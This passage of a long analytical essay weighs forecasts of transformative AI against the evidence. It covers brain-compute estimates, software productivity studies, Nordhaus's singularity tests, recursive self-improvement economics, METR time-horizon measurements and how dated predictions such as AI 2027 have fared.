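Part of the last increase came from comparing the retina and the brain by volume instead of by number of neurons. Nordhaus used a million trillion operations a second, ten thousand times Moravec's highest figure.

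Moravec offered chess as a check. He estimated that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when playing chess, a thirtieth of the brain's capacity. He thought it plausible that Kasparov used his brain on chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, so he could have matched any speed Deep Blue needed by choosing a different fraction. Better programs later needed far less speed. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a grandmaster-level score. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million.

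The hardware arrived roughly on time. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 100 trillion operations a second in 2005, and the American supercomputer Frontier passed Nordhaus's much higher figure in 2022. Personal computers took longer. On Moravec's scale, according to the Foresight Institute, those of 2008 matched only a brain weighing a tenth of a gram. By 2025 a graphics card costing about $2,000 could do around 100 trillion operations a second, but only on work that splits into many parallel parts.

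Blue Gene/L could not hold a conversation because nobody knew how to program it to. Moravec's former adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, had argued that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that the field lacked theory. Both men were partly right. Today's language models depend on ideas developed after 2005, such as the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. But these ideas would have been useless on McCarthy's machines, which ran about a million instructions a second.

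The models also needed a huge amount of text to learn from, and training them took far more computing than answering questions does. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A machine running at Moravec's estimate of the human brain's speed would need more than 6,000 years to do that many, and finishing in a hundred days would require a machine about 23,000 times as fast. Moravec partly foresaw this, suggesting that factories might train robots on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own processors and then copy the results into each robot.

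Access to hardware also mattered. Moravec pointed out that computers became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the machines that AI researchers could afford stayed at about 1 MIPS. He expected the largest computers to remain out of reach because he saw little reason to tie up a $20 million machine imitating one person when millions of people were available. Investors now see it differently, since one trained model can serve millions of users. *Economists debate AI's impact on US GDP growth* (Ovide, 2026) reports that major technology firms expected to spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

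Moravec deserves credit for expecting large gains in machine ability at about the time they came. His timing was partly luck, because the models were trained in data centres with thousands of times the computing power he thought a mind required. More computation was necessary, but when the programs, data and money would be ready could not be predicted from his estimate for the brain.

### From writing code to software that people use

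Programming is a good place to look for the next link because AI tools are already good at it and programmers leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. A comparison within the same year would have been less reliable because many developers who appeared not to use AI were using it privately.

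The three kinds of tools were autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task alone. Developers who had adopted all three saw their gains shrink at each stage between writing code and releasing a product.

| Measure of output | Level after adoption (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
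| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, while releases rose by 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, most sharply in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations.

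A 30 percent rise in releases is still a large gain for a technology that is only a few years old. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and it does not measure quality directly. Earlier work found a similar gap between use and output. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI was writing 29 percent of Python functions in the United States, and that this had raised programmers' quarterly output by 3.6 percent.

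### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose a software release takes 40 hours of work, 20 to write the code and 20 to review and test it. If a machine writes the code instantly, the release still takes 20 hours, so the work as a whole goes only twice as fast.

Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a machine does a fraction f of the work s times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

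1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of the work that speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

The rule gives a rough reading of the GitHub results. If developers became 2.8 times as fast at coding and 1.3 times as fast overall, coding would make up about 36 percent of the work. Demirer and colleagues used a more flexible model that lets developers partly replace human effort at one stage with more output from the stage before. They found very little room for such replacement, and in their model even unlimited automation of the earlier stage yields only a finite gain.

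Defenders of the trend argument reply that a bottleneck lasts only until machines can do that part of the job too. The bottom row of the table supports them, since automating the last one percent of a job removes the limit altogether. A long period of modest gains could therefore be followed by a sudden large one. In Nordhaus's comparison, going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes labour from the calculation. Demirer and colleagues also say that future gains will depend partly on whether AI can take over more of the later stages.

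This reply is sound for human labour, but labour is only one bottleneck. A drug trial takes time because researchers have to wait to see how patients respond, and a factory needs land, power and permits. Law or custom may also require a person to sign off on work that a machine could do alone. A forecaster who expects full automation has to explain how each of these limits will be overcome, and a rising curve of computation per dollar doesn't explain that.

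### Computers and the productivity statistics

Economists had a similar debate about ordinary computers. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour had grown by about 1.5 percent a year since the early 1970s, roughly half the earlier postwar pace, while computing power per dollar had multiplied many times.

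The best answer to Solow is that general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, raise productivity only after a long delay. The economic historian Paul David compared computers to electric motors. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories saw large productivity gains only in the 1920s. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor. The gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Computers seemed to follow the same course when American productivity growth rose to about 3 percent a year between 1995 and 2004.

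Productivity growth then fell back to about 1.5 percent, which fits the view of the American economist Robert Gordon. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Gordon argued that the inventions of 1870 to 1970 changed life in ways that could happen only once. Running water, electric light and the car altered nearly everything people did in a day, while computers mainly changed communication, entertainment and office work. On his account, computers did raise productivity, but by less and for a shorter time than the earlier inventions. Gordon's history can't rule out a larger invention to come, but it shows that one capacity can grow enormously while living standards grow slowly.

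The debate has resumed over AI. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports economist Erik Brynjolfsson's view that American productivity growth doubled in 2025. Brynjolfsson describes a J-curve, in which firms first spend heavily on training and reorganization for little gain, and later reach a "harvest phase". But The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimates productivity growth that year at about 1.9 percent, just under the long-run average. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* likens recent productivity growth to that of 2009, when firms cut labour faster than output fell. It contrasts this with the late 1990s, when output growth sped up.

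Building data centres for AI complicates the figures further, because the spending raises measured output before anyone has used the AI to produce anything. The Economist cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that such spending accounted for about 90 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025. According to Ovide, other economists think AI spending added very little once they allow for imported chips.

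None of these figures is close to transformative. At 3 percent a year, the pace of the late-1990s boom, output per hour doubles in about 23 years. Nordhaus set his threshold for an economic singularity at 20 percent annual growth, which would double output in less than four years.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus thought the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily producers can replace one input with another. If it is above 1, firms can keep shifting production toward cheap information, and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, scarce inputs limit growth however cheap information becomes.

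A standard production formula shows how much depends on this number. Let X be the amount of effective information capital, set at 1 to begin with, and hold labour constant. Output is then

Y = (X^ρ/3 + 2/3)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity, and capital initially receives a third of all income. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the cube root of X. The table is an illustration and does not come from Nordhaus. In it, X doubles fifteen times, a roughly 33,000-fold increase.

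| Elasticity σ | Output multiplied by | Capital's share of income afterwards | Most that output can ever multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 412 | 80% | No limit |
| 1 | 32 | 33% | No limit |
| 0.8 | 4.4 | 4% | 5.1 |
| 0.25 | 1.14 | Almost 0 | 1.14 |

The last row uses the elasticity that Demirer and colleagues estimated between AI output and human effort in software. It would be wrong to apply that estimate to the whole economy, where firms have many more ways to adjust. But the same growth in capacity could raise output 400-fold or by 14 percent, and we can't tell which to expect from a graph of computing speed.

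Estimates for the whole economy are close to 1 and too uncertain to settle the question, so Nordhaus looked for other signs of an approaching singularity. His American data ran to the mid-2010s.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Unclear |
| Productivity growth rises | No |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but about a century from the threshold |
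| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes, but more than a century away |
| Statistics miss a surge in productivity | No |

In *Failed Singularity Model*, Robin Hanson counted four of the six predictions in an early version of Nordhaus (2021) as rejected. The journal version also included tests of wages and the price of capital goods. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the journal version, reports that wage growth was slowing and that capital other than computers was getting cheaper only slowly.

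The tests are good evidence that computing had not begun to transform the American economy by the mid-2010s, but they are weaker as a forecast. Capital's share of income stood near 40 percent and was rising by about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, it would take about 80 years to reach the 80 percent at which growth takes off in Nordhaus's simulation. That calculation assumes a constant rate of increase, whereas the share follows a curve in his model. The tests would also miss a sudden change, because if machines become able to replace most workers only after passing some threshold of ability, data from before the threshold won't show it.

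Repeating the tests would partly solve this problem. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now applies Nordhaus's indicators to current data, with fixed rules for grading the strength of each sign. The lab cautions that positive signs would be consistent with an AI-driven takeoff but would not prove that one was coming.

### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

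Transformative change might come faster if AI speeds up AI research, as Vinge expected. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this feedback would make progress accelerate without more researchers or chips. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests.

In their calculation, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year, which adds about seven points to the index. Research effort has also been tripling each year to produce that gain. If the number of people and chips stopped increasing, the seven-point gain would have to triple research productivity to keep up the pace, so each point would have to raise productivity by roughly 15 percent.

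The actual gain per point seems to be lower than the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points above the company's model of February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's fourfold estimate is probably too high.

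The margin between the 9 percent and the threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. Replacing the threefold figure with this one would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, less than the 9 percent. If research effort were growing tenfold a year while algorithms improved threefold, the threshold would rise to about 32 percent. OpenAI says the share of its research computing that goes to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than before. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough and expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

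Acceleration could also stop soon after it began. If AI improves only one of two processes needed to train a model, the other becomes the bottleneck. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Full automation would not guarantee acceleration either, because discoveries may keep getting harder to make, as they have in chip design.

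Fast progress alone doesn't show whether feedback is strong enough for AI research to amplify itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that this amplification could start before anyone sees an acceleration, and that rapid progress can also happen without it. Companies that share improvements might together cross the threshold for self-amplification even if no single company does.

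Even sustained acceleration in AI research might not quickly affect the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to come first in narrow abilities, such as coding and mathematics, where a machine can check its own answers. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

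### Measurements that would settle the matter

The most useful measure of whether ability leads to adoption is finished work that people use. Researchers could repeat the GitHub study with each new generation of tools and include large companies' internal software. If releases and app use began to rise as fast as commits, the human bottleneck would be easing. If commits rose another tenfold while releases barely increased, the bottleneck argument would be much stronger than it is now.

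Nordhaus's economic indicators are more informative together than separately. Layoffs can make productivity growth jump for a year, and higher rents can raise capital's share of income. But if productivity growth and capital's share both rose for several years while the stock of information capital grew rapidly, the combination would be hard to explain without widespread automation.

AI companies hold most of the data on how AI progress feeds back into AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI models. They also call for randomized trials of how much a more capable model adds to researchers' productivity. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or twice both. If doubling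 the researchers alone would add little, then a shortage of chips would soon limit what millions of automated researchers could achieve.

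## How forecasts with fixed dates have turned out

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such machines within thirty years for the past thirty years. Someone who keeps saying "in thirty years" can never be wrong, because the deadline keeps moving. Vinge wanted to avoid that ambiguity, so he said he would be surprised if his forecast came true before 2005 or after 2030.

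Printing dated forecasts in a book also reduces the effect of selective memory. Readers can go back to the whole list and count the misses as well as the hits, and a date gives them a reason to check on an event that didn't happen.

Vinge's paper quotes an older forecast by I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The century ended without one. Good's argument about self-improving machines is still famous, much more so than his failed date.

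A fixed date doesn't make a forecast testable if the forecaster won't commit to an outcome. Broderick describes a 3,300-page study of the world in 2025 that the US Air Force released in June 1996. More than two hundred people took part, and they organized it around six scenarios. In one, multinational corporations run world affairs, and in another, 15 percent of people are rich and the rest have nothing to lose. The year 2025 has passed, but the six scenarios differ so much that very few outcomes could count as a miss.

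### The dates Broderick collected

Broderick recorded firmer dates in *The Spike* and in his essay "Tearing Toward the Spike". He had fixed the list by 2001, before any of the dates arrived, so he could not have picked forecasters because their predictions had come true.

| Forecaster | What he expected | Due | Outcome | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Clemmensen | A self-improving superintelligence on the Internet | Before 1 May 2006 | Missed | Nothing |
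| Hans Moravec | Universal robots | 2010 | Missed | Whether they are only late |
| Peter Cochrane, head of research at British Telecom | Human-level machines | 2016 | Missed | Whether they are only late |
| Ray Kurzweil | Cheap computers with the capacity of a brain | About 2019 | Missed by his own figure for the brain | His 2029 date for human-level AI |
| Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher | Nanoassemblers, machines that build things atom by atom | 2020 | Missed | Whether they are possible |
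| Vernor Vinge | The singularity | About 2020 | Missed | His wider window, 2005 to 2030 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI | The singularity | 2020 at the latest | Missed | Nothing |

None of the seven forecasts came true on time. Kurzweil's came closest, though how close depends on the estimate of the brain's speed. He put it at 20 million billion calculations a second. In 2019 a graphics card costing about a thousand dollars did roughly 10 trillion ordinary operations a second, too slow by a factor of 2,000. Closing that gap would take 11 doublings, or about 22 years at one doubling every two years. Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed was lower, at 100 trillion calculations a second, which is only ten times the card's speed.

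Moravec's forecast of universal robots by 2010 is harder to defend. Shops sold robots that vacuumed floors by then, but a universal robot was supposed to take on new chores with a change of program. In 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid household robot that still relied on remote human operators for difficult chores.

All seven forecasts missed, but this is weaker evidence than seven independent misses would be. If the forecasts were independent and each had an even chance of coming true, all seven would fail only once in 128 tries. But Clemmensen, Cochrane, Vinge and Yudkowsky were predicting much the same event for similar reasons, so one shared mistake could have made all four wrong. Broderick was also writing a book about the Spike and naturally quoted people who expected it soon. His list is a fair test of the enthusiasts of the 1990s but provides little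 evidence about forecasters in general.

### A trend in the forecasts themselves

Yudkowsky had an even earlier date than the one in the table. In October 1997, in a mailing-list thread about Broderick's book, he gave 2008 as the most probable year. He got it by extrapolating other people's forecasts. As he remembered it, the expected date of the singularity had been 2035 in 1980 and 2020 in 1995, so it was moving one year closer every year. If the expected date in year t is

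D(t) = 2035 − (t − 1980)

then the forecast and the calendar meet when D(t) = t, halfway through 2007.

Yudkowsky called this extrapolation from only two points his "oddest calculating method yet". Hal Finney answered that the singularity always seemed to be 20 to 30 years in the future, as AI had been since the 1950s. He thought people can guess what will happen in the next ten years, so they predict wonders just after that. Yudkowsky replied that the old AI forecasts had been wild optimism, not extrapolations from past rates of progress, but his own extrapolation also turned out to be wrong.

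Finney also predicted that computer technology would hit "a big wall" within ten years, because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage as they shrank the parts of a chip. He was right about the voltage. Chip makers ran into that limit around 2005, and processor speeds stopped climbing at three or four billion cycles a second. But the makers kept shrinking transistors and put several processors on each chip, so total computing power kept growing. Judged strictly, his forecast was wrong, though it was much better informed than most failed forecasts.

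Vinge said that a levelling-off of hardware in the early 2000s would be a sign that his forecast was failing. This mostly did not happen, because computation per dollar kept improving even though clock speeds levelled off.

### The dates still open

Vinge's window closes at the end of 2030. He also listed changes people should see on the way, such as automation of higher and higher-level jobs, followed by true technological unemployment. But Vinge, who died in 2024, gave no test for greater-than-human intelligence and did not require it to come from a machine alone, so an admirer could claim the forecast came true on quite weak evidence.

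Kurzweil's 2029 forecast is easier to check because he bet on it. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet $10,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side for the same amount. In this test, judges hold typed conversations with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. Under the bet's rules, three judges spend two hours with each candidate. To pass, the machine must fool at least two of the judges, and they must also rank it at least as human as two of the three people.

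Language models have already passed easier versions of the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time after five-minute chats. The bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor involves two hours of questioning by someone trying to identify the machine, which is much harder. Its rules make clear what the two men disagree about, and hardly any other forecast in this debate is that clear.

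### METR's time horizon

The dates forecast for a singularity arrive only once every decade or two. Forecasts of a quantity that researchers measure every few months can be tested sooner. The best-known such quantity in AI is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

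Fox describes how researchers calculate a model's time horizon in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. They record how long human experts take to do each task, then estimate how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50 percent, or 80 percent in a stricter version. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to the time human experts need, and the model itself may finish in minutes.

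METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* takes its task times from professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. The tasks are self-contained, so a two-hour task would take two hours for a new hire who has never seen the project, and less for someone who already knows it.

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Taking 207 days as the doubling time, and starting from the 60 minutes of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the expected horizon d days later is

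H = 60 × 2^(d/207) minutes

Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, in February 2026. The formula gives a horizon of 3.2 hours for that date, but METR estimated about 12. The old trend would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027, thirteen months later. Growth from 1 hour to 12 in 346 days is a doubling every 97 days.

The result looks different at the 80 percent level, where METR's original figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 15 minutes.

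| Model | Trend, 50% success | Measured, 50% | Trend, 80% success | Measured, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.3 hours | 26 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.2 hours | about 12 hours | 48 minutes | about 63 minutes |

The GPT-5 measurements come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the website LessWrong. At an 80 percent success rate, GPT-5 was almost exactly on the old trend, and Opus 4.6 was ahead of it by only about a third. Most of the unexpected progress is on tasks that the models complete about half the time.

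### How far to trust the measurements

METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Even the low end is above the old trend's 3.2 hours, but the implied doubling time could be anywhere from about 57 to about 149 days. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where the model's ability ended.

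METR also changed its scale in January 2026, when it expanded the test set from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR 2026). People had been timed on only 5 of those 31, and METR estimated how long the others would take. The new scale raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 2.3 hours to about 3 and lowered the estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 from 9 minutes to 4, and both changes make growth look steeper. METR first put Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, then lowered that to about 12.

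In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human task times would affect the trend. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between testers would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same factor does not change their growth rate. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and recent progress would be even faster than it looks.

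A statistical objection affects the older data more than the recent data. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30, so a slight improvement in a model can lengthen its horizon a lot within that range. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and OpenAI's o1, in December 2024, about 40, so much of the rise between them took little improvement. The growth from one hour to twelve is outside that range, and there longer tasks are harder for AI.

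Other critics doubt that the tasks resemble work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that a program scores every task, that none involves dealing with other agents, and that the model is seldom penalized for mistakes. He also considers the sample of human testers biased and far too small, and concludes that the benchmark gives almost no information about whether AI will replace workers. His criticism affects what anyone may infer from the trend about jobs or research, but not the test of the trend itself, which was a forecast about METR's tasks.

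### How AI 2027 has done so far

The most closely watched dated forecast of recent years is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected growth to be faster than exponential and included enough numbers for readers to check the forecast.

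Early results fell short of the scenario's forecasts. The forecast for the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 85 percent by the end of August 2025. Commenters in the LessWrong thread put the actual score at about 75 percent. One of them noted that the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve put the 80 percent horizon at 4 hours at the end of 2025. In February 2026 the best model managed about one hour. The scenario's writers graded their own predictions for 2025 and judged that events had moved more slowly than forecast.

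Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he reported that this hadn't happened. He estimated the doubling time at 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Extending GPT-5's 2.3-hour horizon at the fastest of these rates gives under 6 hours for February 2026, so his updated trend was too slow as well.

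By spring the forecasters were moving their dates closer. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he used a doubling time of four months instead of five and a half. He had also cut the 80 percent horizon that he thought such an AI would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a plain exponential, that cut brings the date forward by 1.6 doublings, or about six months, and that part of the shift came from his judgement.

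In August the same three forecasters, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses". They explained that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite one would. They now preferred to estimate the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtract 1 so that no speed-up counts as zero, and extrapolate the doubling of the result. This measure is closer to the event they want to date, but the estimates of the speed-up are uncertain.

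### The estimate of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval, 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

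Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. Progress had been behind that forecast in early 2026 but was now ahead of it on this measure. In August Kokotajlo had given even odds that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would exist before 2029. All the forecasters in the group now thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed down.

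The evidence for the reversal is limited. The 2025 checks compared test scores and time horizons, while this one compares an estimated rate of acceleration, so *AI 2027* may be ahead on one measure and behind on the others. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration factor as low as 1.3. If AI caused 80 percent of that acceleration, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.24, and the five-month lead would shrink or disappear.

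Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports further reasons for caution that METR listed. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look like an acceleration. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying this evidence could help competitors. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation. A skeptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) objected that the report "is missing too much".

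The result surprised people who follow the field closely. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had already described a similar surprise in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. She had recorded forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, and a month later her figures for software engineering seemed much too conservative.

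### Real research tasks

Later that month, evidence from everyday work pointed to much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the share of the company's research tasks that AI agents complete without help.

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If agents fail more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, their horizon on this work is at most a few hours. Eight months earlier, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The type of work matters too. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

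In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technologist and science fiction novelist Ramez Naam used such figures to argue that both *AI 2027* and extensions of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He found that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than either predicted.

OpenAI's percentages support him on the level but are mixed on growth. Fitting a METR-style curve to the two data points for each month gives a 50 percent horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. At that rate it doubles about every five months, faster than METR's original trend. The 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Curves fitted to two points are very rough, and 16 minutes is far outside the range of the data, but METR's benchmark also showed fast growth at 50 percent and much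 slower growth at 80. Agents now succeed at some long tasks, but their reliability on short ones has improved much less.

METR tried to measure work that is harder to check in its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. Models' abilities on checkable tasks were still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). But when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend measured on work that a program can mark may not hold for choosing what to research.

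### Extrapolation and expert judgement

The best record of what experts expected comes from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent results in earlier tournaments, predicted future scores on AI tests. The superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it an 8.6 percent chance. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores.

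Because these forecasters gave probabilities, anyone can score them with a common measure called the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. On the gold medal, the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the specialists 0.84. A bad score on one event could be bad luck, since events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen, but the superforecasters had also given the actual results on four AI benchmarks an average probability of only about 10 percent, and the specialists about 25 percent. The institute concluded that both groups had underestimated progress.

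METR's trend line, like expert opinion, was too low. Its error was less serious, because it tracked the right quantity and was only about a year late. It was also nearly right about the 80 percent horizon. Experts who expected the trend to bend upward did worse in 2025, when *AI 2027* forecast an 80 percent horizon about four times too long. For a capacity measured on a fixed set of tasks, a plain exponential has been a decent guide a year ahead, and forecasts that departed from it have been both too high and too low.

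Extrapolation also requires judgement, though, because a forecaster has to decide how far back to look. Greenblatt's doubling times of 135 and 210 days come from the same series. The length of the forecast matters too. One year was 1.7 doublings on METR's old trend, while Cochrane and Merkle were looking fifteen or twenty years ahead to machines that nobody had built.

### Forecasts due by 2030

| Due by the end of | Forecaster | Forecast | Main difficulty in grading it |
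|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | AI Futures Project | An AI able to replace a company's whole research staff | Assumes no deliberate slowdown |
| 2027 | *METR Time Horizons* | Horizon growth falls back from about tenfold a year | Tests may be too short to measure it |
| 2028 | Mowshowitz | Something close to such a researcher, if nobody slows down | No probability given |
| 2029 | Kurzweil | A machine passes the Turing test | Little, because of the bet's rules |
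| 2030 | Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence | No agreed test |

*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January revision, predicts a slowdown because companies had rapidly increased the share of computing they spent on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. That share can't keep multiplying once it is a large part of the total. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 at under 50 percent but says he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

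The condition about slowing down could make several of these tests inconclusive. Anthropic's chief executive has publicly called for a slower pace, and other companies have backed him. If these companies slow down and 2027 passes without an automated researcher, the forecasters can say their condition wasn't met, as Vinge could have if there had been a general war. The forecasters could prevent some of this dispute by writing down now what would count as a slowdown.

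Vague probabilities are another avoidable problem. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI, as saying that there is "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people. A reader could take that to mean 5 percent or 40 percent. If no such disaster has happened by the end of May 2027, nobody will be able to call the forecast right or wrong, or use it to judge how much to trust his next one.

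The time horizon is the clearest test of whether growth has sped up. If it doubles every 207 days from 12 hours in February 2026, it will reach about 120 hours by the end of 2027, or three weeks of full-time work. If it doubles every 97 days, it will reach about 1,700 hours, or ten months of full-time work. Even measurements as noisy as METR's could distinguish these outcomes, provided someone has built tasks that long by then and paid people to do them.
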